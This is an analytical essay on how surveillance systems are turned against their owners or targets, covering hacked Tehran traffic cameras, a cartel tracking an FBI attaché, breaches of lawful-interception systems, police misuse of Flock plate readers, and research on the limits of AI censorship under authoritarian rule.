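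An outsider may get into a camera system by exploiting an unfixed security flaw or a weak password, or by recruiting someone who works with the cameras. A recruit can give access even to a network not connected to the internet. The outsider then secretly copies the footage, and software searches the copies for patterns that someone eventually uses against a person.

Camera footage can reveal when someone is at work even if he never appears in it. Suppose an official works at an office on 10 of the 20 working days in a month, and a car parks nearby on exactly those 10 days. If an unconnected driver parked there on 10 days chosen at random, the chance of matching all of them would be 1 in 184,756. The car probably belongs to the official's guard or driver, and from then on its presence shows when the official is in. Coincidences are more common in practice because people keep regular weekly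 schedules, but a few more months of footage would rule most of them out.

Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its attack of October 2023, according to Israeli media. In June 2025, Iran took control of a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel just before a missile hit the building, according to the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) describes a surge in attempts to hack cameras in Israel, Cyprus, Lebanon and several Gulf states from 28 February 2026. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, attributes them to Iran and thinks the pictures help Iran assess missile damage and sometimes aim missiles. It counted attempts, some of which may have failed.

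### Tehran's warnings

Iran has put tens of thousands of cameras in its capital in response to waves of protest. In the subway, facial recognition identifies women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. The most recent wave of protest, in January 2026, ended in a crackdown that killed many thousands of people.

Outsiders had been getting into Iranian cameras since at least 2021, when an exile group leaked footage of abuses at Evin, a Tehran prison notorious for holding political prisoners. The prison had lost exclusive use of its cameras, but the leak hardly harmed the prisoners and let the public see how guards treated them. In 2022 another group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and it published gigabytes of footage and internal data.

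According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used hacked cameras in Tehran during the 12-day war of June 2025 to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian.

Iranian Brigadier General Gholamreza Jalali said in 2025 that security cameras contained code that sent their pictures to servers elsewhere, according to Jalopnik's *Israeli Spies Hacked Traffic Cameras*. In September Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel." That autumn a Tehran city councillor, Mehdi Abbasi, confirmed that Israel had used images from the traffic cameras and called for tighter checks on foreign-made equipment, according to Investor.bg's *Хакнати пътни камери са позволили наблюдение и локализация на Али Хаменей*.

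Iran would have struggled to replace the cameras, because sanctions make it difficult to buy current hardware and software. It often relies on older systems and pirated programs instead. The government could have turned the cameras off, but it would then have faced the January protests without its main means of identifying protesters. If that is why they stayed on, Iran had become dependent on its cameras, like an agency that can't do without its tags. Iran did restrict mobile phone use by leaders' security guards. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, 2026) that this set Israel back only temporarily, because guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

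### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli jets struck a compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several top commanders. It was the opening attack of a joint war by the United States and Israel against Iran.

Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had been watching through nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) reprints the account. The system sent encrypted copies of the pictures to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards of senior officials liked to park their own cars. Algorithms added to the files on these guards, recording their addresses, working hours and routes, and which officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life".

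Much of this depends on people whom the reporters did not name.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Israel had access to Tehran's cameras in 2025 | Named Iranian politicians |
| Israel had access to nearly all the traffic cameras for years | Two unnamed people in the Financial Times; one unnamed person in the Associated Press report |
| One camera showed where guards parked | One unnamed person in the Financial Times; two in the Associated Press report |
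| The CIA had a human source on the meeting | Two unnamed people in the Financial Times |
| American intelligence enabled an Israeli strike | General Dan Caine, the top US officer, at a press briefing |

The two news organisations may have spoken to the same people, or to people from the same agencies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Intelligence officials could also have reason to exaggerate the cameras' role if that drew attention away from an informant. The Iranian warnings are better evidence that the breach was real, since the politicians were admitting something embarrassing. But the warnings came months before the strike, so they can't show what part the cameras played in it.

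Cameras alone could not have supplied everything the attackers knew. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Israel learned a meeting planned for Saturday evening had moved to the morning. A camera can show cars arriving, but news of a change of plan has to come from a person or a message. In the Financial Times account, the American human source was "more concrete" than the cameras and the penetrated phone networks. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the CIA had learned of the gathering and told Israel. Israel had also been monitoring meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year.

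In July, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed the attackers' knowledge of the meetings on an "information breach that probably still exists," according to Republic World's *Internal Security Breach Behind Ali Khamenei's Assassination Remains Unresolved, Warns Abbas Araghchi*. He likewise did not single out the cameras.

The cameras probably contributed most in the months before the strike, by helping Israel work out which guards and cars belonged to which leader. On the day of the strike, Israel could use them to confirm that officials were on their way. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is at the location. Amit Assa, a former official in Israel's domestic security service, said that seeing a person's face on a screen helps in deciding whether to strike.

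*Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev and Diamond, 2026) quotes an Israeli source who described the wider system as a "target production machine". The system turns information from cameras, informants, intercepted calls and satellite pictures into map coordinates, which a team of people checks. Its limits showed in early March, when Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing the next supreme leader, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

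### An attaché in Mexico City

The US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes how a drug cartel tracked FBI personnel through a city's cameras.

In 2018 the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín Guzmán, the Sinaloa cartel leader known as El Chapo. Someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker, who had watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of its incoming and outgoing calls.

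The hacker then used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people he or she met, according to the FBI. Phone records could show where the attaché was, but the cameras could also reveal contacts who had never telephoned. The FBI agent on the case said the cartel used the information to intimidate, and sometimes kill, potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

These claims carry more weight than an anonymous briefing because they come from an inspector general's audit, but the auditors were repeating what others had told them. A person tied to the cartel described the hacker's phone work, and a single agent supplied the link to the killings. The auditors blacked out parts of the published version, which gives neither the number of victims nor the dates of their deaths. It also includes no explanation of how the hacker got access to the cameras. He may have broken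 in or paid someone who had a login.

News reports tended to be more definite. CyberScoop's *Hacker helped kill FBI sources, witnesses in El Chapo case* describes a hacker who "infiltrated cameras and phones". Reuters originally used "hacked phones" in the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), then corrected it. The difference between hacking a phone and using phone data matters because call records and locations can come from a phone company, in which case a more secure handset would not have helped.

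The cameras belonged to Mexico City, so the FBI could not fix them. It could only change how its own staff met people, and it was slow to do so. In December 2022, four years after the tip, the inspector general called the FBI's response to this kind of surveillance "disjointed and inconsistent". The FBI then moved the threat to its top tier of risks and formed a team of senior executives to deal with it. The audit found that the team had worked from a list of general weaknesses and may have missed many specific ones that the FBI's counterintelligence division had already identified. Much of the advanced training was still optional.

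### Access built in by law

Police who want to know whom a suspect calls need help from the suspect's phone company. *Lawful interception* is the built-in access that lets authorities collect communications under a legal order. In the United States, a 1994 law requires telephone carriers to design their networks so that they can provide this access.

After a court approves an order for a phone number, the carrier's staff enter the number in an interception system. The network then sends investigators information about that number's calls, and copies of the calls themselves if the order allows it. A *pen register* collects the numbers that a phone calls, and a *trap-and-trace device* collects the numbers that call it, but neither records what anyone says.

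Wiretapping creates two valuable collections: the carrier's list of numbers under surveillance and the investigators' store of results. The list is useful to spies even if they never hear the conversations. Suppose a foreign intelligence service runs ten agents in the United States and obtains the list. If two agents' numbers are on it, the service can warn those agents or use them to feed the FBI false information. It also learns that the other eight are probably not under this kind of surveillance and can continue their work.

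Intruders may also use their access to listen to calls. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown people secretly activated the interception functions in Vodafone's network and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

Iran created a similar risk when it forced the country's internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut citizens off. Officials' messages passed through the same hubs, and Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had penetrated them. A former Western intelligence official said that someone hidden there could collect the emails, messages and calls of guards, advisers and relatives.

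### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's own network

In 2024 American investigators discovered that a group they call Salt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese government, had broken into major US carriers. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* lists AT&T, Verizon, Lumen, Charter and Windstream among the victims, along with companies in dozens of other countries. The group also got into systems that handle court-authorised wiretap requests. China denies involvement.

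In 2026 intruders broke into an FBI surveillance system. The FBI noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network on 17 February, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the 'Sophisticated' Hack of Its Surveillance System*. The FBI told Congress that the network was unclassified and held pen-register and trap-and-trace results, along with personal information about the subjects of its investigations. It described the techniques as sophisticated and said the intruders had used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure.

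By 2 April the FBI had concluded that the breach was a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). This legal category requires an agency to notify Congress within seven days. A breach can qualify by putting personal data at significant risk, so the label does not prove harm to national security. TechRadar's early account had not established how the intruders got in. Officials later determined that they had come in through an outside vendor, and the FBI had begun a criminal investigation, according to Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*.

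The FBI had not yet said publicly how much data the intruders saw or how long they had access. An anonymous source told CNN that the breach also affected systems for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants, which would make it considerably worse than the loss of call records.

China is only a suspect in the February breach. Several news outlets named it, citing unnamed officials and congressional sources, and some commentators raised Salt Typhoon as a possibility because of its actions in 2024. In August, the US government blamed QTFY, a Chinese state-backed group, for breaches at several federal institutions, including the Justice Department (Kelly, 2026, *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*). The FBI is part of that department, but this is not enough to attribute the February breach to QTFY.

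Critics blamed staff cuts. Damon Small, a director of the security company Xcape, called the breach a "textbook example" of what happens when an agency loses experienced people. But one round of dismissals probably came too late to explain the breach. The FBI's director dismissed almost two dozen employees, many of whom worked on cyber and counterintelligence cases, days before the war with Iran began on 28 February, and the FBI had probably noticed the intruders by then. Earlier cuts at other cybersecurity agencies could have mattered more, though nobody has shown that they let the intruders in.

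In September a hacking group claimed responsibility for stealing FBI data that revealed which employees worked on surveillance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*). In November unnamed sources told the Associated Press that hackers had got into the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database in which American police look up wanted people and stolen cars. President Trump said he knew about it and that "it's not good" (Miller, 2026, *FBI's NCIC criminal database hacked, sources tell AP*).

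### Can the state keep the access to itself?

In *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) uses the example of Mexico City to argue that whoever builds a surveillance system cannot control who will use it.

Investigators want wiretaps that work on any customer, from a distance and without the customer noticing, and these features are equally useful to a spy. Secrecy is a particular problem because a customer who can't detect a legal tap can't detect an illegal one either. Carriers also let few employees see the list of taps, so few people are in a position to notice an extra one.

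Defenders of built-in access can reply that most break-ins exploit ordinary carelessness. Manufacturers had already issued patches for all five camera flaws that Check Point Research linked to the Iranian attempts, some of them available since 2017. In a 2026 scan, security engineer Paul Marrapese found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds, almost 2,000 of them in Iran. Thieves also steal from banks through online accounts, and banks usually respond by improving security rather than abolishing the accounts.

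Investigators also need call records, which may be the only way to find a kidnapper's accomplices before they move the victim. American intelligence agencies make a similar case for Section 702, a separate programme that intercepts the communications of foreigners abroad. They call it essential for preventing terrorist attacks, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*. The agencies are judging a tool they use themselves, but they also know more than outsiders about what it has achieved.

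Carelessness explains the camera takeovers better than it explains the wiretap breaches. Intruders reached the FBI's network through a vendor, even though the bureau investigates hackers. But even cameras are hard to secure completely. Israel has some of the world's best cybersecurity specialists, and Iran still used a camera outside the Weizmann Institute. That was the year before Eyal Hulata, a former Israeli national security adviser, said the country had so far been able to defend itself against Iranian cyberattacks. Many cameras belong to shops and householders who never install updates, and updates can't prevent an employee from selling a login.

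If 50 hypothetical carriers each have a 2% chance of a serious breach every year, and the breaches are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one carrier is breached within a year. Cutting each carrier's risk to 0.2% lowers the yearly figure to about 10%, but the chance of at least one breach over ten years is still 63%. The improvement is well worth paying for, because the risk takes about ten years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in one. But a lawmaker who requires the access permanently should still expect somebody else to use it eventually.

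The known cases are enough to reject a promise that only the state will ever use such a system, but not to determine whether the access does more harm than good. The number of break-ins per network is unknown, because nobody publishes a count of the networks that stayed secure and successful spies hide their access. The number of crimes that investigators could solve only with this access is also unknown.

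The cases also do not show that removing built-in access would have kept everyone safe. Phone companies would still hold call records for billing, and Tehran would still have traffic cameras even if it had never had a protest. But a carrier without an interception system would have no ready-made list of people under investigation for a spy to steal. Collecting less data would also leave an intruder with less to search. In Mexico City, though, even a few days of stored video might have been enough to identify a witness, and a hacker who could watch the cameras live would not have needed stored video.

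## Misuse by authorised users and exposure of officers

A police officer already has a login to the surveillance system, so he can misuse it without breaking in or paying someone inside, as a spy or criminal would have to. If he uses it to follow a former girlfriend, he has taken control of it for his own purposes instead of police work.

The best-documented cases involve American number-plate readers. Campaigners who map these readers count more than 140,000, 81% of them in the network of one supplier, Flock Safety of Atlanta, according to Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026).

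### A reason nobody checks

An officer types in a plate, or a description such as a green saloon with a flag sticker, and Flock's system lists when and where cameras recorded a matching car. The officer must first choose an offence type from a menu and can also type a reason, according to Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract*. The third most common reason among Cleveland police was "Other".

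Software can require an officer to enter a reason for a search, but it cannot ensure that the reason is true. Lawyers suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 licence plate reader searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed.

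Misuse is harder to catch when the officer logs a plausible reason for the search. In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an officer allegedly searched for the same plate 53 times in six months, according to WOWO's *Reynoldsburg Officers Step Down Following Investigation Into Flock Camera Searches*. The logged reason was theft until April and a missing or runaway person in June. A lieutenant compared the entries with the case information and saw no apparent connection to the plate. The officer resigned a day before her administrative review.

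Random checks would often miss a pattern like this. Norfolk's officers ran about 9,600 searches a month. If a supervisor read 100 of them at random each month, an officer who made 53 improper searches over six months would have a 57% chance of having none of them read. Even if the supervisor did read one, the reason recorded would be "theft", as it is for many honest searches. A supervisor who instead counted how often each officer had searched for each plate would notice the 53 immediately.

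Flock's newer audit tool looks for unusual search patterns. When police in Shively, Kentucky, switched it on, it immediately flagged about 2,000 searches for two vehicles linked to the mother of an officer's child, WDRB reports. The officer had run 241 searches in one 20-day stretch, or about 12 a day. The woman had an order of protection against him, according to the Institute for Justice, and he faces criminal charges.

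### Audits that came late

In Katy, Texas, prosecutors allege that an officer tracked his ex-wife from November 2024 to April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. The department has no record of anyone auditing his searches before she complained in October 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*. Monthly random audits and quarterly audits of every user first appear in a policy file dated September 2025.

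An audit can also miss misuse that it was not designed to detect. Columbus, Ohio, reviewed its Flock records in 2026 and found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million, only one of them by a Columbus officer. The review did not flag an officer who had searched for a single vehicle more than 200 times. A USA Today database revealed that officer's searches, according to WYSO's *Ginther suspends Columbus' use of Flock license plate cameras* (2026), and the mayor suspended the cameras while the city investigated. In Milwaukee, a detective assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of Flock was later alleged to have tracked two people himself for a year.

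Officers may also keep access to a surveillance system when they no longer have a reason to use it. An Akron officer opened the Flock camera system several times while on paid leave, according to records cited in News 5 Cleveland's *Former Akron officer's Flock camera access under investigation*. The city has since fired him on other grounds, and the county sheriff's office is investigating the searches. He has not been charged over them, and his purpose is unknown. Akron officers can use the system from their phones, so putting an officer on leave does not end his access unless somebody also closes his account.

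### What 197 incidents can show

By autumn 2026, the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their cameras, had compiled a database of 197 incidents from news reports and public records.

| Category | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-law-enforcement use | 89 | Personal or unspecified misuse by someone with access |
| Stalking | 56 | Tracking a partner, a romantic rival or a relative |
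| Error | 31 | Misread plates and misinterpreted data |
| Other misuse | 21 | Unauthorised sharing and other breaches of policy |

Of the 197 incidents, 145 concern people accused of using the system for personal or unspecified reasons. They include a part-time dispatcher in Highland Heights, Ohio, who resigned amid allegations of running thousands of improper searches over several years. Several officers allegedly tracked colleagues. In Alpharetta, Georgia, an internal investigation concluded that a patrolman had followed both a former partner who worked for the department and another officer he mistook for a rival.

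The total is a poor measure of how common misuse is. Eight suspended officers in one Georgia county account for eight entries, while a single entry covers 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by agencies outside California. Many entries are allegations that no court has tested. The database leaves out readers mounted on police cars and can't include misuse that nobody has detected.

The record of incidents partly reflects where people have looked. About a third of the incidents are from Georgia, which has roughly 3% of the American population. Georgia's officers may be worse than others, but the state also has a specific offence of misusing a plate reader, which Ohio lacks, and its agencies have been auditing their systems. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes the firings and arrests that followed. By mid-November, the Atlanta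 station that produced CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* had counted more than three dozen officials arrested or charged since August.

### Who else can search

According to Hinds in *The Unblinking Network*, Flock's customers can share their records with one other agency, a statewide pool or the whole country. In May 2025, a Texas deputy looking for a woman suspected of having an abortion searched 6,809 networks with 83,345 cameras.

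Every data-sharing agreement gives access to people the operator did not hire and cannot discipline. Police in Savannah, Georgia, shared data with more than 1,700 agencies. If each had 30 users, 51,000 outsiders could search Savannah's records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was not one of these agencies, but an ICE agent gained access because his wife, a Savannah officer, gave him her login. Auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates on her account, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. He said every name he ran was an ICE target. The city fired her for breaking its policy, but investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's plate-reader law.

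The police department in Oxnard, California, had set its Flock system to share data only within the state. An audit then found that Flock had enabled a "nationwide query", which opened the data to agencies in other states without a borrowed login and without the department's approval or knowledge, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags*. Oxnard suspended the cameras.

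Dayton, Ohio, banned immigration searches of its licence plate reader data, but a former police commander never put in place the safeguards to enforce the ban, according to WYSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026). The city found more than 7,000 immigration-related searches by outside agencies and suspended its fixed cameras in spring 2026. Workers then pulled black bags over all 72. The cameras were already inactive, but residents could not see that.

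Those 7,000 searches did not necessarily locate anyone in Dayton, because a nationwide search checks every connected network, whether or not the car has ever been there. WVXU's *Akron removes its Flock cameras from nationwide searches* (2026) reports that Akron concluded the "vast majority" of outside searches of its cameras were nationwide ones that did little or nothing for local safety. The city withdrew from nationwide searches in October but kept sharing within Ohio. Out-of-state police who have reason to think a suspect is in Akron can still ask the city directly.

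Switching the cameras off can be difficult too. Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using its three cameras, but Flock told the city not to remove them, and a Flock employee was unsure whether anyone could disable them remotely, according to 404 Media's *Flock objects to our removing their equipment*. Verona also resorted to covering its cameras with bags.

### Flock's answer, and what the cameras solve

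Flock says that its customers own and control their data, that it deletes the data after 30 days by default, and that permanent logs let agencies catch misuse. It denies having any contract with ICE. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has called publicly reported misuse rare among more than 6,000 customers. The database's 145 cases of personal or unspecified misuse amount to about one for every 40 customers, which supports his claim if most misuse comes to light. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the Shively officer's searches went unnoticed until the department turned on a new tool.

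In August 2026 Flock announced that all its police customers would have to adopt stronger checks by the end of the year. These include automatic flags for suspicious searches, restrictions on the accounts that make them and a link between each search and a criminal investigation. The flags and restrictions should catch obvious repeated searches. A required case number will be less useful unless someone opens the case, as the lieutenant in Reynoldsburg did. Flock has also shortened the storage period it recommends, which limits how far back a new search can reach but does little about an officer who searches every day and keeps his own notes.

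The cameras help to solve crimes. *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, published by Engadget, reports that they contributed to at least one murder case and to breaking up a group that robbed cars. Akron's public safety chief gave councillors three examples of crimes solved or residents helped. According to Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, police leaders value the cameras for finding stolen vehicles and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that they deter car theft. This evidence shows that the cameras are useful, though not how useful. It supports having cameras, but not letting thousands of distant agencies search them. Akron's review suggests that a city can end that access and keep most of the benefit.

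### Officers in their own records

A plate reader photographs every passing car, including unmarked police vehicles and the cars that officers drive home. A few weeks of sightings can suggest where an officer lives, when she works and whom she meets. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested one of their own officers in June 2026 for allegedly looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at the request of a drug suspect. An authorised user can do this without hacking the system, unlike the hacker who followed an FBI attaché through Mexico City's cameras.

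Cases like this suggest that strict audits can serve the police as well as the public. The investigator in Charlotte and the officers whose colleagues allegedly stalked them had as much to gain from a prompt audit as anyone outside the force.

Faulty equipment can also expose officers. According to Engadget, in December 2025 Benn Jordan, a musician who investigates surveillance equipment, found at least 70 Flock cameras whose live video anyone could watch online without a password. Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* reports that many were Condor cameras, which follow people rather than vehicles and can zoom in on faces. The reported footage shows children on swings and people walking dogs. Nobody has reported criminals using the footage against police, but an exposed camera near a police station could show who works there.

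### A camera taken from its pole

In September 2026 a group of hackers took down a Flock camera, copied its storage and passed on the files, which the magazine WIRED and the technology site 404 Media examined together. Over about three weeks the camera had photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated close to 1.6 million images, or about 32 per vehicle, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. Some of the storage was unencrypted, and the hackers could open videos and images of passing vehicles, although Flock had described its cameras' encryption as solid.

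The software was built to detect people as well as vehicles, and it recorded where in the picture each person appeared, but the reporters found no evidence of facial recognition beyond what comes with the Android operating system. The camera also made some odd mistakes, such as taking a flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag for a number plate. It logged about 27,000 times when it failed to save a picture because its storage was full, so it probably held far fewer images than it had taken.

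None of this reveals much about the central network. The camera crops its pictures and sends them over the mobile network to Flock's servers, which read the plate and identify the make and model. According to beSpacific, the searchable records are also on those servers. A stolen camera can therefore reveal what passed one spot, but not who searched for it, which agencies shared the result or how long Flock kept it. Those details matter more for the misuse described above, and an audit log can provide most of them. Flock said that removing the camera was illegal, that nobody had reported a weakness to it, and that it had too little detail to assess the claims.

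### When the public searches for the police

Members of the public can now use face recognition on officers. In 2023 activists in Los Angeles published the names and portraits of more than 9,000 police officers, which the city had released under public records law. The city said it had included some undercover officers by mistake, and it sued unsuccessfully to get the pictures back. In 2025 the artist Kyle McDonald put up a website that compares a photograph of an officer with such portraits and suggests a name.

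People have good reasons to want software that identifies officers from photographs, since someone whom an officer has hit cannot easily complain about him if he hides his badge and refuses to give his name. But the software can suggest a lookalike, as police face searches do, especially if the man in the photograph is not in the collection of portraits, as a sheriff's deputy might not be. No second person has to check the match before a stranger posts it online, and the officer it names may then get threats over something he did not do.

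Police also worry about disclosures that do not name anyone. An intelligence bulletin from Colorado warned that people were using a public map of plate readers to find and destroy them, according to 404 Media's *The government is monitoring anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram accounts*. Vandals have attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states. Publishing camera locations mainly endangers equipment, and residents need those locations to debate the cameras at council meetings. 404 Media also reports that other documents advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock. Being vague in public may protect an investigation, but vague entries in the search log also make it harder to catch an officer who uses the system to stalk someone.

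The hardest decision is whether to publish the search logs themselves. Macon County, North Carolina, published 159 pages of them in November 2026, with officers' names and most of their stated reasons for searching. According to WFAE's *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026), the logs showed that one deputy, whom the sheriff had already fired for misuse, ran 28% of all searches. A heavy user may simply have a job that needs many searches, but such a high share is worth asking about, and publishing that figure puts officers at little risk.

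Publishing the plates that officers searched for is riskier, because a suspect could find out that police were looking for him or identify the investigator on his case. Yet a woman in Stow, Massachusetts, who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer, used a website that lets people check whether police have searched for their plate and learned that he had been tracking her. An auditor outside the force could have run the same check for her without showing the log to everyone else. That arrangement would protect undercover officers better than an open log, but it would help victims only if the auditor answered quickly and did not need police permission to see the log.

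## Misled rulers and security forces run by software

A police chief can audit an officer who tracks his former wife, and a court can punish the officer. Mistakes and abuses by the people who run the state are harder to correct. Researchers worry that surveillance gives rulers a false picture of the people they watch, so their control is weaker than they think. They also worry that automated police and armies could make a ruler, or whoever controls the software, too powerful, because he would no longer need thousands of people to obey him.

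### What frightened people leave out

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, trace the first worry to the economist Ronald Wintrobe. In 1998 he argued that repression can leave an autocrat less secure, because he learns less about who is discontented. The criticism that reaches him is a product of two things:

visible criticism = share of people who are unhappy × share of them who dare to say so

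Suppose 30% of people in one city are unhappy and 5% of those dare to say so. In another city, 10% are unhappy and 15% of those speak up. In both cities 1.5% of people criticise the government, so software that counts critical posts will rate them the same, although the first has three times as much discontent. If the police in the first city become harsher and only 2% of the unhappy still speak up, visible criticism there falls to 0.6%, and the software will rate it as calmer than the second.

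Rulers know about this problem. Farrell (2023) writes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that this is why some of them run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. These help, but people who suspect that the police will see their answers have the same reason to lie to a pollster as to keep quiet online. The danger for the ruler is that a small protest may show everyone at once how many others are angry, as happened in East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia in 2010.

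### Ten million posts

Eddie Yang, a political scientist who was then a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, asked whether machine learning can solve the dictator's dilemma. His paper "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma" used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Farrell reports that Yang judged how sensitive each post was with a model that a Chinese social media company had built for that purpose.

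Yang found that censorship software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that the drop was larger in a crisis, according to his abstract, reprinted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The software learns to recognize dissent from old posts by people who were already avoiding dangerous subjects or using coded language. In a crisis some of them write plainly, and the software was trained on few posts like that.

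Collecting more posts of the same kind barely helped. If one domestic post in 100,000 is openly hostile to the government, a million posts contain 10 examples. On an uncensored site where one post in 100 is hostile, a million posts contain 10,000, and the censor would need a billion domestic posts to match that. Even then, the domestic examples would come from unusually brave or careless people, who may not write like everyone else. Yang (2024) argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more computing power does not solve the problem either.

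The software did become significantly more accurate when Yang added foreign data, in this case posts by Chinese-language Twitter users. Free speech abroad can therefore improve censorship at home. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author add that censored and propagandistic text can also influence AI developed in democracies.

Yang measured how well software sorts posts, which does not show whether a government will survive. Censors can delete by hand what the software misses, and the Chinese Communist Party governed for decades before it had any such software. The technology has also changed since his experiment. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes Chinese authorities using large language models to automate censorship and enhance surveillance. Developers often train these models on text from many countries, so the training data may already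 include the foreign examples that Yang had to add. Carnegie Endowment (2026) still regards the lack of honest data as an inherent limit on AI censorship, because people keep adapting by staying silent or using coded language.

Better language models would probably ease Yang's dilemma when the task is to recognise hostile posts, but they help much less when a ruler wants to know what people think but don't post.

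### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A year before Yang's paper attracted attention, *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) made the broader argument that AI could undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). This was a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested that AI would turn the concentration of information in one place from a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage.

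Rulers can be misled before any software is involved, because an official whose promotion depends on a quiet district has a reason to report that it is quiet. A model trained on such reports cannot distinguish a calm district from one where officials hide unrest.

The software can also create its own evidence. Two districts might have equal amounts of dissent, though last year's records happen to show 60 cases in one and 40 in the other. If the software divides 100 informants in the same proportion and each finds one case, this year's records will again show 60 and 40, so the forecast will appear correct. If the security service instead sends all 100 informants to the district with the higher forecast, the next records will show 100 cases there and none in the other, where dissent can grow unnoticed.

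Police forces in democracies can fall into the same loop when they send patrols to the places where they have made the most arrests. But newspapers, defence lawyers and opposition politicians in a democracy can point out the error without going to prison. Farrell and his co-authors expect the loops to be worse in autocracies because fewer people there can openly criticise such errors.

The Party has hired private companies to watch public opinion online and spot trouble before it spreads, according to the Journal of Democracy. Unlike local officials, who have reason to find no trouble, a company that wants its contract renewed has some reason to find it. The ruler has to guess whose reports are more distorted.

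Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims", which seems fair. The loop works mathematically, but nobody has shown a government making a disastrous decision because its software had misread the public. If this happened, it would be degraded control across a whole state.

### Where facial recognition worked

The best evidence on the other side concerns police purchases in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter.

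That pattern makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because places with a lot of facial recognition often have a lot of unrest too. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not depend on what the police have bought. They estimated when each place was most likely to have unrest, based on 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they compared places with more and less facial recognition under similar conditions.

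Favourable weather led to more unrest everywhere, but the effect was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition. Where the police had also bought surveillance cameras, the effect fell by at least half, though cameras without the software made no clear difference.

The researchers also checked whether well-run local governments both bought more technology and had fewer protests. Facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest. This makes good government a less likely explanation, though it does not rule out other measures that the police took at the same time.

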